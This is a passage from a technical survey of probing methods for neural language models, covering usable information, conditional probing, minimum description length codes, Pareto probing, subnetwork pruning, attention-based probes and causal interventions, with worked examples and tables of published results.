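Zhu and Rudzicz trained MLP probes for part-of-speech tagging on multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish. They tried more than 10,000 combinations of settings, averaged the results for each over four random seeds, and checked whether selectivity and information gain ranked the combinations similarly.

| Rank correlation between | English | French | Spanish |
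|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity (accuracy) and gain (cross-entropy) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Selectivity by accuracy and by cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gain by accuracy and by cross-entropy | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

They reported that the two criteria "highly agree", and Belinkov later described them as almost equivalent in theory and practice. Correlations of 0.09 to 0.16 do not support this, since they mean that a probe's rank by selectivity barely predicts its rank by information gain. The other two rows show that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy changes the ranking just as much, which is a reason to distrust all these rankings. The criteria agreed better on general advice. Both favoured a little weight decay and, on BERT, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units rather than linear or larger probes.

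### Information for a limited predictor

A more fundamental reply came from work that was not about probing. In standard information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed to count only what a limited predictor can use. They first choose a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, a set of functions that turn an input into probabilities for the labels. The family must also be able to ignore the input. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach,

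$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

and the usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that the input brings:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family of functions, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

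For example, let $a$ be 1 if a sentence's subject is singular and −1 if it is plural, and define $b$ the same way for the verb. The property is whether the subject and verb agree.

| Subject | Verb | $a$ | $b$ | Agree? | $a \times b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| singular | plural | 1 | −1 | no | −1 |
| plural | singular | −1 | 1 | no | −1 |
| plural | plural | −1 | −1 | yes | 1 |

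Together, $a$ and $b$ determine agreement, so if all four cases are equally common, their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, so a linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, and the $\mathcal{V}$-information for linear probes is 0 bits. Suppose a network computes $a \times b$ and appends it to the vector. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because $a$ and $b$ already determine the product. But a linear probe can now read off the answer, so the $\mathcal{V}$-information rises to 1 bit. In the same way, BERT can make syntax more usable than it is in the sentence without adding any information.

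$\mathcal{V}$-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues derived limits on the estimation error, which shrinks with more examples and is larger for more complex families. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses their idea, applying it to comparing networks, and notes that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. The definition makes the dispute about simple probes explicit but does not settle it, because it does not tell researchers which family to choose.

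In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised their own earlier account. They wrote that it had considered only the limiting case of unlimited data and computing power, in which nobody would need a pretrained model. Their new measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the information available to a probe that has seen $N$ labelled examples. It can be negative. With very little data, BERT's vectors led the probe to overfit and predict worse than it would have without them. In English, with plenty of data, the BERT variant ALBERT provided the most information. As $N$ grows, the measure approaches $\mathcal{V}$-information for the probe's family, or ordinary mutual information if that family includes the true probabilities.

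*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) gives an argument for limited probes. A probe whose weights can hold only a limited number of bits can't memorise the labels of a much larger dataset, so if the model's existing weights contained nothing about the labels, the probe's training accuracy would fall towards chance. High accuracy therefore shows that the information comes from somewhere other than the probe. This rules out memorisation by the probe, but a network with random weights also preserves information about the labels, so the argument doesn't show that the model learned anything relevant.

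### What a representation adds to a baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) brought $\mathcal{V}$-information into probing in *Conditional probing*. They agreed with Pimentel and colleagues that mutual information can't distinguish BERT's vectors from a scheme that gives every sentence its own arbitrary number. Pimentel and colleagues had inferred that probing makes little sense, but Hewitt and colleagues concluded that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They treated the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, such as the structural probe's linear map, as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, and argued that researchers should choose it for reasons independent of the score.

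They also changed how probing studies use baselines. Studies usually subtract the baseline's score from the representation's score, as Pimentel and colleagues did when they estimated the gain. Subtraction can make a representation appear to contribute nothing even when it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks. For example, a representation might contain the tags of only those words whose tag is not their most frequent one. These are about a tenth of all words in the Penn Treebank, so the representation would score far below a lookup of each word's most frequent tag.

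Conditional probing gives the baseline $B$ to both probes. One receives $B$ together with the representation $\phi(X)$, and the other receives $B$ together with zeros:

$$\text{PERF}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{PERF}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

In the example, the first probe could tag every word correctly, and the difference would be the missing tenth. If performance is measured as negative cross-entropy, this difference estimates the usable information that the representation adds to the baseline. With probes of unlimited power, the two methods would give the same result for a baseline computable from the representation. They differ for linear probes because a deep layer may still contain a word's identity in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

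Hewitt and colleagues tried this with linear probes on ELMo, using its context-free input vectors as the baseline. The figures are in bits.

| Property | Usual method: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Type of dependency link | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
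| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the first layer's lead shrinks to 0.01 or 0.02 bits. This answers the question Hewitt and Liang left open. The second layer looked worse at tagging mostly because word identity is harder to read from it, but the conditional results don't reproduce its clear lead in selectivity.

Differences this small are uncertain. A probe that also receives the baseline can ignore it, so the conditional figure should never be lower than the usual one. For sentiment on layer 1, however, it is 0.01 lower, so the estimates must contain errors of about that size.

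Conditional probing made a clearer difference on RoBERTa's twelve layers. The usual method showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the decline was in information the input vectors already provided, while information from context lasted into much later layers. The results for entities and sentiment stayed the same.

### The same problem in causal methods

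Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that these difficulties also arise when researchers intervene in the model instead of training a classifier on its vectors. They studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The experimenter transforms a hidden state with an invertible function, called the alignment map, and replaces part of the result with the corresponding part from another input. The experimenter then reverses the transformation and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually train the alignment map and restrict it to linear functions.

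Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, under certain conditions, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. They assumed, as in the 2020 argument, that no layer loses information about the input. They also assumed that the inputs can be numbered, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. A successful test is therefore uninformative unless the researcher limits the map.

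They confirmed this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm picks the answer based on the order of the names. Of four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest had learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm nevertheless fitted all four, and the fit was perfect even when the models' weights were random. In a smaller network trained to compare inputs, the relevant variables had seemed harder to find in the third layer when linear maps were used. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared.

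The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find one that works on new inputs. The learned maps failed on test sentences containing names absent from training, so testing on sufficiently different data rules out some spurious fits. The linear maps followed the 410-million-parameter model's own progress on the task more closely than the non-linear ones did. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not formally justify preferring linear maps, and they remarked that the probing literature had never settled the equivalent question.

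Researchers have mostly settled for the convention of using one family of probes to compare parts of a model. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends this and describes probes as often linear, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still calls the preference for simple probes disputed. Using one family makes scores comparable, but the ranking may hold only for that family, as the vanishing difference between layers in Sutter and colleagues' small network illustrates.

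## Measuring how easily a property can be extracted, 2020 to 2022

If a contextual representation contains all the information in the sentence, the useful question is how easily a probe can extract a property from it. Accuracy is a poor measure of this, because two probes can be equally accurate even if one needed a thousand labelled words and the other a million, or if one has ten hidden units and the other a thousand. From 2020, several groups therefore measured how much labelled data a probe needed to predict well, how large it had to be, or both. Their methods removed some arbitrary choices from probing studies, but each left others in place.

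### Labels as a message

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treated probing as data compression. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for every word in a corpus, but only Alice has the part-of-speech tags. She wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. The minimum description length (MDL), or codelength, of the tags is the length of the shortest message that lets him recover them all.

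Without a probe, Alice can give all $K$ possible tags codes of equal length, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits per word. A probe lets her use short codes for the tags it considers likely. In an ideal code, a tag with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.95, the tag costs 0.07 bits, and if the probe gives it only 0.05, the tag costs 4.3 bits. (A tag can cost less than one bit because the code handles many tags together.) For $n$ words with vectors $x_i$ and tags $y_i$, the message takes

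$$L_p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This is the cross-entropy that ordinary probes already minimise in training, added up over all the words. Better predictions therefore mean a shorter message.

Bob can't decode the message without the probe, however, and he doesn't have it. If the codelength left out the probe, Alice could shrink the message to almost nothing by using a probe that had memorised every tag. The codelength therefore has to account for the probe, and Voita and Titov did this in two ways.

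### Sending the probe: the variational code

Alice can send Bob the probe's weights and then the tags, but sending every weight in full would take far more bits than sending the tags without a probe. An MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo has about 2 million weights, which take 66 million bits at 32 bits each. Sending all the tags of the Penn Treebank training set without a probe takes only about 5 million bits.

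The variational code is much cheaper because it describes each weight only as precisely as necessary. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the weights. Training then produces a second distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the others. The codelength is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[L_{p_\theta}(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n})\big]$$

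The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and it grows as $\beta$ moves away from the prior. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the tags, by the earlier formula, when the probe's weights $\theta$ are drawn from $\beta$. Training minimises the sum, so the probe becomes more complex only if this removes more bits from the second term than it adds to the first. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours weights of zero, which removes unnecessary units during training and shows how large a probe the task requires.

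### Learning along the way: the online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending weights altogether. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed, and divide the data into blocks. She sends the first block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the codelength is

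$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels of two classes, such as noun and verb, and two representations, A and B.

| Block | Probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | nothing | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
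| 300 labels | first 100 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.9 | 270 |
| 600 labels | first 400 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.6 | 360 |
| All 1,000 | | | 370 | | 730 |

Both codes are shorter than the 1,000 bits Alice would need without a probe, but A's is much shorter than B's. Compression, the uncompressed length divided by the codelength, is 2.7 for A and 1.4 for B. A third representation might need 0.9 bits per label in the second block and 0.2 in the last. Its final probe would predict as well as A's, but its code would be longer, at 490 bits, because the probe learned more slowly.

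The length of the online code also includes bits that account for the probe, even though the probe itself is never sent. Suppose that a probe trained on all 1,000 labels of representation A could encode them at 0.15 bits each, or 150 bits in total. The other 220 bits of the 370-bit online code are needed because that probe was not available from the start.

According to Voita and Titov, Zhang and Bowman had indirectly accounted for the effort needed to extract a property by reducing the probe's training data, and Hewitt and Liang had done so by reducing the probe's size. The online code measures how much data a probe needs, and the variational code measures how large the probe has to be. Voita and Titov regard both as signs of how regular the relation between vectors and labels is.

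### Real and random labels

They first tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's control task for part-of-speech tagging, using the same ELMo vectors and the large MLP probe that had shown low selectivity. Layer 0 is ELMo's input layer, whose vectors don't depend on context. Codelengths are in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy: real tags | Control | Variational code: real tags | Control | Online code: real tags | Control |
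|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but the random labels take about 1.7 times as many bits to encode. On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits. Training with the variational code also prunes the probe. For layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random labels. This training automatically found small probes that could still tag well, which Hewitt and Liang had searched for by hand.

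Codelength distinguishes the real tagging task from the random-label task better than accuracy does, but some of the difference comes from the labels and would appear with any representation. A probe cannot predict a random label until it has seen the word once, so even an ideal probe needs several bits to encode the label of each new word. A probe can often predict a new word's real tag from the word's vector.

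Hewitt and Liang had found layer 2 more selective than layer 1, but with the online method, layer 2's code for the real tags is 19 kilobits longer. Codelength measures how easily a probe can learn the tags from a layer by any means, including memorizing each word's tag. It therefore doesn't correct for word identity, which is easier to read from layer 1 and helps shorten that layer's code.

### Ten probes and five seeds

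Codelength would be of little use if it depended on the probe as much as selectivity does, so Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but codelength was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Across the probes, the online codelength for the real tags ranged only from 163 to 173 kilobits on layer 0, 87 to 96 on layer 1 and 107 to 116 on layer 2.

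The control codelengths varied much more, from 275 to 438 kilobits on layer 0. The smallest probes needed the most bits because they had trouble memorising the labels. The paper's statement that MDL results are stable across settings therefore holds for the real tags and for the ranking of the two tasks, but not for the size of the gap between them.

Random seeds, which set a probe's starting weights, affected accuracy more than codelength. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, so the seed determined which layer scored higher. Over five seeds, the codelengths of the layers stayed clearly apart. This is probably because accuracy on this task is close to its ceiling, so a difference of about 100 words or fewer, out of 56,684 in the test set, decided the order. Codelength also depends on how confident the probe is about each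 tag and how early it learned to predict it.

### Trained and untrained ELMo

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained input vectors but had random weights in the layers above them, using seven of Tenney and colleagues' edge-probing tasks. The table gives results for layer 1, with online codelengths in kilobits.

| Task | Accuracy: input vectors | Untrained | Trained | Codelength: input vectors | Untrained | Trained |
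|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relations | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

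The trained layer has the shorter code on every task. On parts of speech, the untrained layer is 2.1 points less accurate and its code is 53% longer. Voita and Titov report that the untrained network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. This is true of compression, but compression is a ratio and exaggerates differences between short codes. On parts of speech, the untrained layer saves 62% as many bits over the input vectors as the trained layer does and gains 68% as much accuracy, so codelength and accuracy give similar results. The two are also close on constituents, at 12% in bits and 16% in accuracy.

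The general pattern has exceptions. With the variational code, coreference takes slightly fewer bits on the untrained layer 2 than on the trained one (54.3 kilobits against 56.8). The paper describes the trained layer 2 as worse than layer 1 on all tasks, but with the online code, the trained layer 2 is slightly better on entities and relations.

### How many labels to send

Both accuracy and codelength depend on the size of the probing dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues explained this in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) with a curve that plots a probe's loss (its average cross-entropy on new data) against the number of labels it has trained on. An ordinary probing score is one point on the curve. Mutual information corresponds to the value the curve approaches with unlimited data and a powerful enough probe. Online codelength is the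 area under the curve, up to the size of the dataset.

If the curves of two representations cross, the one with the smaller area under its curve can change as the dataset grows. Whitney and colleagues construct an example in which one representation is a copy of the correct label with occasional errors, and the other is a string of bits that determines the label by an exact rule. A probe can use the noisy copy immediately but never becomes perfect, while a probe on the bits makes no mistakes once it has learned the rule. The noisy copy therefore has the shorter code on a small dataset and the longer code on a large one.

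They found the same effect in ELMo, using the part-of-speech data and probe from the control-task experiments. Codelengths here are in nats (1 nat = 1.44 bits).

| ELMo layer | Codelength, 461 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 | more than 474,838 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 474,838 |

The input vectors appear to be the best representation with 461 labels but are clearly the worst with 474,838. A researcher with only the small dataset could not have told from either accuracy or codelength that the ranking could change with more labels.

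Whitney and colleagues therefore ask the researcher to decide in advance what loss, $\varepsilon$, counts as solving the task. The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the number of labels that a probe needs to reach this loss, as in the last column. The surplus description length adds up only the part of the loss above $\varepsilon$:

$$m_{\text{SDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\big[L(i)-\varepsilon\big]_+$$

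Here $L(i)$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ labels, and the brackets replace negative values with zero. In the invented example above, a tolerance of 0.3 bits gives representation A a surplus of 70 bits in the first block, 60 in the second and none in the third. The total of 130 bits would stay the same if the dataset grew, while the ordinary codelength would keep rising. Representation B never reaches the tolerance, so we know only that its surplus is at least 430 bits. For the same reason, the 461 ELMo labels gave only lower bounds.

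The result no longer depends on the size of the dataset, provided it is large enough, but it does depend on $\varepsilon$ and the probe. With a larger $\varepsilon$, the input vectors might well have scored better, since they performed better over the first few hundred labels. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data, or to the level of performance an application requires.

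Most later studies have kept the original codelength. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the online code because ordinary probing results depend so heavily on the probe's settings. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which looks for features of speech sounds in models of word formation, instead reports compression, which measures codelength relative to the uncompressed length, so that it can compare languages with datasets of different sizes. This only partly removes the effect of dataset size, because labels take fewer bits to encode as the probe learns. In the invented example, A's compression is 1.6 after 400 labels and 2.7 after 1,000.

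*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series, and combines it with a control task. To save computation, it keeps updating one probe on a mix of new and old data instead of retraining it for each block. By its criterion, a selective probe should not be able to compress the control labels at all. Voita and Titov's large probe did not meet this criterion, because it memorised the labels of recurring words and so compressed the control labels to between a seventeenth and a seventh of their original length.

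### Accuracy plotted against complexity

Codelength combines a probe's quality and complexity in one number. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) reports them separately. Tiago Pimentel had argued earlier that year for using the most accurate probe available, but this paper accepts that accuracy alone would only tell us about the sentence. It adds that simplicity alone gives an equally absurd result, because if only the simplest probes count, the best representation is a one-hot encoding, which identifies each word and contains nothing else. A very simple probe can hardly use more than the word's identity, which this encoding provides in the most convenient form.

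They therefore trained many probes on each representation and plotted accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these optimal probes form a curve, the Pareto frontier. Take four invented probes, on a complexity scale from 0 to 1:

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.60 | yes |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.75 | yes |
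| R | 0.5 | 0.70 | no, Q is simpler and more accurate |
| S | 0.8 | 0.80 | yes |

The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises the curve in one number. Here it is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.58. Pimentel and colleagues advise researchers to publish the curve as well, since the number alone would again hide the trade-off.

Everything then depends on how one measures complexity, and they tried four ways. Two apply to linear probes and concern the weight matrix $W$. Its rank is the number of independent directions in the representation that the probe uses. Its nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. Training can limit the nuclear norm gradually, by adding a penalty to the loss:

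$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$$

Here $t_i$ is the label, $h_i$ the vector and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty is equivalent to a particular prior over the weights, which connects the method to MDL. This equivalence is also why they object to codes that rely on a prior, since anyone can choose one that makes a favoured probe look simple.

The other two measures need no prior and work for any type of probe. In one, the experimenter shuffles the labels over all the words and records how many labels the probe can memorise. In the other, the experimenter also shuffles the words themselves, so that the probe cannot exploit sentence structure. Both measures differ from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks in that each occurrence of a word gets its own label and the score is the accuracy on the training data. Neither measure requires inputs to recur,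 so in principle both also suit properties of whole sentences.

When probe complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors beat multilingual BERT at every level of complexity on part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. The one-hot vectors had an advantage because the measure left out much of the learning. Each word started with a random vector, which training adjusted along with the probe, but the measure counted only the probe's own weights. The fastText vectors stayed fixed, so this doesn't explain their success.

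### The call for harder tasks

The curves for tagging were also nearly flat. Probes with little capacity to memorise did as well as larger ones on part-of-speech tags, and nearly as well on naming the link between two given words. Across the study's five languages, simply assigning each word its usual label scored 72% to 87% on tags and 58% to 68% on links. Pimentel and colleagues called such tasks "toyish" and concluded that they hide what BERT has learned.

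They proposed full dependency parsing instead, where the probe has to find the head of every word in a sentence. Their probe was an existing parser without its LSTM, so any information about context had to come from the representation. The table gives Pareto hypervolumes, with complexity measured using shuffled labels.

| Language | Fixed random vector for each word | One-hot, learned with the probe | fastText | BERT |
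|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT leads by a wide margin in English and Finnish and by a small one in Turkish. In Marathi it falls slightly behind fastText, possibly because there is very little annotated text in that language. One-hot vectors now come last in every language. They probably make shuffled labels easier to memorise because training adjusts them, and this measure counts such memorisation as complexity.

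These results support the call for harder tasks, but a harder task requires a larger probe, which involves more design decisions. If researchers plot a whole curve, they don't have to pick a single probe, but they still have to choose a measure of complexity, which Pimentel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

### Letting the data choose the probe

A related approach gives each representation the probe that suits it best. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, scored every combination of representation and probe by its Bayesian evidence. This is the probability that the combination assigns to the correct labels before any training, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows:

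$$p(\pi \mid h, P) = \int p(\pi \mid f)\, p(f \mid h, P)\, df$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the labels, $h$ for the representations and $f$ for the probe's outputs. $P$ specifies the type of probe and the prior over its weights.

To see why this favours moderate complexity, suppose ten words each have one of two labels, which makes 1,024 possible labellings. A probe that can produce only four of them, all equally likely, gives each a probability of 1/4. A probe that can produce all 1,024 with equal probability gives each 1/1,024. If the correct labelling is among the four, the simple probe's evidence is 256 times that of the other probe. Otherwise it is zero. The negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence is a codelength, which in the first case is 2 bits for the simple probe and 10 for the other, so the method is closely related to MDL.

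Immer and colleagues tested linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers on 28 tasks. For word-level properties and dependency links, the best probe was usually non-linear, which counts against choosing linear probes by default. Linear probes could also be too complex. On German part-of-speech tasks, a linear probe on BERT overfitted without strong weight decay, and in English the best linear probes had many weights close to zero. FastText beat BERT on tense and on every word-level property in Turkish, whose words consist of many regular parts that fastText represents directly. BERT was better at labelling dependency links in all six languages.

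Immer and colleagues also report that random representations never beat trained ones, and present this as a solution to the problem that Zhang and Bowman raised. However, their random representations were easier to beat than Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, which preserved both the word and traces of its neighbours. Immer and colleagues either drew a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, which contains no information, or gave each word one fixed random vector.

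Selecting probes by evidence removes the need to justify one particular probe, but the researcher must still choose which probes and priors to compare, so the objection about priors from *Pareto Probing* also applies.

### Probing by pruning the model

All these methods add a classifier to the model and then try to account for what it learned. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, instead removed parts of the model. They kept BERT's weights as they were, but searched for a subset that performs the probing task when all the others are set to zero. Each weight or group of weights gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. Training adjusts the masks, with parameters $\theta$, to minimise

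$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x;\phi * Z),y\big)\Big] + \lambda R(\theta)$$

where $\phi$ is the model's weights, $Z$ the masks and $R(\theta)$ the expected share of masks that aren't zero. A small output layer, which is also trained, turns the result into labels. The comparison was with an MLP probe with the same kind of output layer.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained input vectors | All weights random |
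|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| | MLP | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| | MLP | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Entities | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| | MLP | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

On trained BERT, the subnetwork probe is more accurate than the MLP probe on all three tasks, by over 10 points on parsing. According to the paper's abstract, it is also less accurate on random models, which would mean that the probe learns less by itself. This is clearly true only for entity recognition on the model with all weights random. On part-of-speech tagging, the subnetwork probe is more accurate than the MLP probe on both random models.

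Cao and colleagues measured a probe's complexity as the number of bits needed to transmit it, which is one bit per mask. When each mask covers a whole weight matrix, BERT needs only 72 masks, and those 72 bits were enough for high accuracy on tagging and parsing. The MLP probe's accuracy fell sharply once it was limited to about 20,000 bits. The 72 bits exclude the output layer, whose weights are ordinary trained numbers, so the complete probe is much larger. The comparison is still reasonable because both probes have an output layer.

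The subnetworks also offered a new way to study the order in which BERT's layers encode linguistic properties. Subnetworks for parts of speech had most of their remaining weights in lower layers than those for parsing, and those for entities had them in higher layers still. This is the same order as in the pipeline described by Tenney and colleagues. In the model with random layers, the remaining weights were spread evenly across the layers.

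Pruning BERT produces a different network, and finding that network involves learning. Cao and colleagues cite work in which an image network was adapted to new tasks by learning masks alone. The researcher also has to decide how many weights share a mask and how strongly to penalise the weights that remain. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the method to find subnetworks in Transformers that have to handle new combinations of familiar parts.

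### What the model's own parts could extract

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, proposed a less arbitrary way to choose a probe, which is to give it exactly the same form as the component of the model that receives the representation. Alain and Bengio's linear probe is a special case, since it has the form of a network's last layer. Probes for other components can be more powerful than a linear probe, but no more powerful than the components themselves.

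They applied the principle to attention heads, the units that compute a Transformer's attention weights. Only these units can combine information from several words, so any use of syntactic links between words has to pass through them. Their attentional probe computes a weight for each pair of words in the same way as a head does, by applying a softmax to

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top Q r_j$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the words' vectors and $K$ and $Q$ are matrices of the same size as in the model. The probe learns its own $K$ and $Q$. To get the probability of a parse tree $a$, it multiplies the weights $w_{ij}$ of the tree's links and divides by the total for all possible trees:

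$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'}\prod_{(i,j)\in a'} w_{ij}}$$

The researchers measured usable information in the sense of Xu and colleagues, with all attention heads of this size as the predictive family. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its parse tree on average. The probe could extract 28.0 bits from layer 7 of multilingual BERT, 27.7 from layer 7 of ALBERT and 25.5 from layer 9 of RoBERTa. It extracted far less from an untrained BERT. When they forced $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, which makes the probe resemble the structural probe, it extracted at most 23 bits. Earlier work therefore probably underestimated what attention could use. The 31.2-bit estimate comes from a deep neural probe, and such estimates tend to be too low, so the share that attention can extract may be somewhat smaller than the reported 82% to 90%.

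The principle determines the form of the probe for a given component, but the researcher must still choose the component and decide how its output should represent the property. The result is also only an upper limit on the information that the component uses. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights from BERT's own attention heads into the same formula, without training, none of the heads produced trees that closely resembled the correct ones. Different heads may follow different types of link, or they may make little use of information that they could extract.

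## Whether the model uses what the probe finds, 2018 to 2022

No probe can show whether the model uses the information the probe extracts, because the probe has no effect on the model's output. From 2018, researchers therefore began changing the vectors, or the model's training data, and checking the effect.

*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) gave an early sign that models may not use what probes find. It tested LSTMs on supplying missing suffixes in Basque. Probes could largely recover the information needed for the right suffix from the networks' states, even when the networks predicted a wrong one.

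### Correcting a network in mid-sentence

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used a probe to repair such errors. They tested a published LSTM language model on subject–verb agreement, as in "The dog chases the cat". The test had 41 ordinary sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, and nine nonsense versions of each, made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical category. The model passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

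The group trained probes to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural from the network's states after each word. In the upper layer, one probe was right 91% of the time in sentences where the network chose the correct verb, but only 65% of the time where it didn't. Separate probes for each position showed that the two sets of sentences already differed at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

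Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened at the subject. They stopped the LSTM there, computed the error $E$ of the probe's prediction, and moved the state $h$ a small step in the direction that reduced the error:

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

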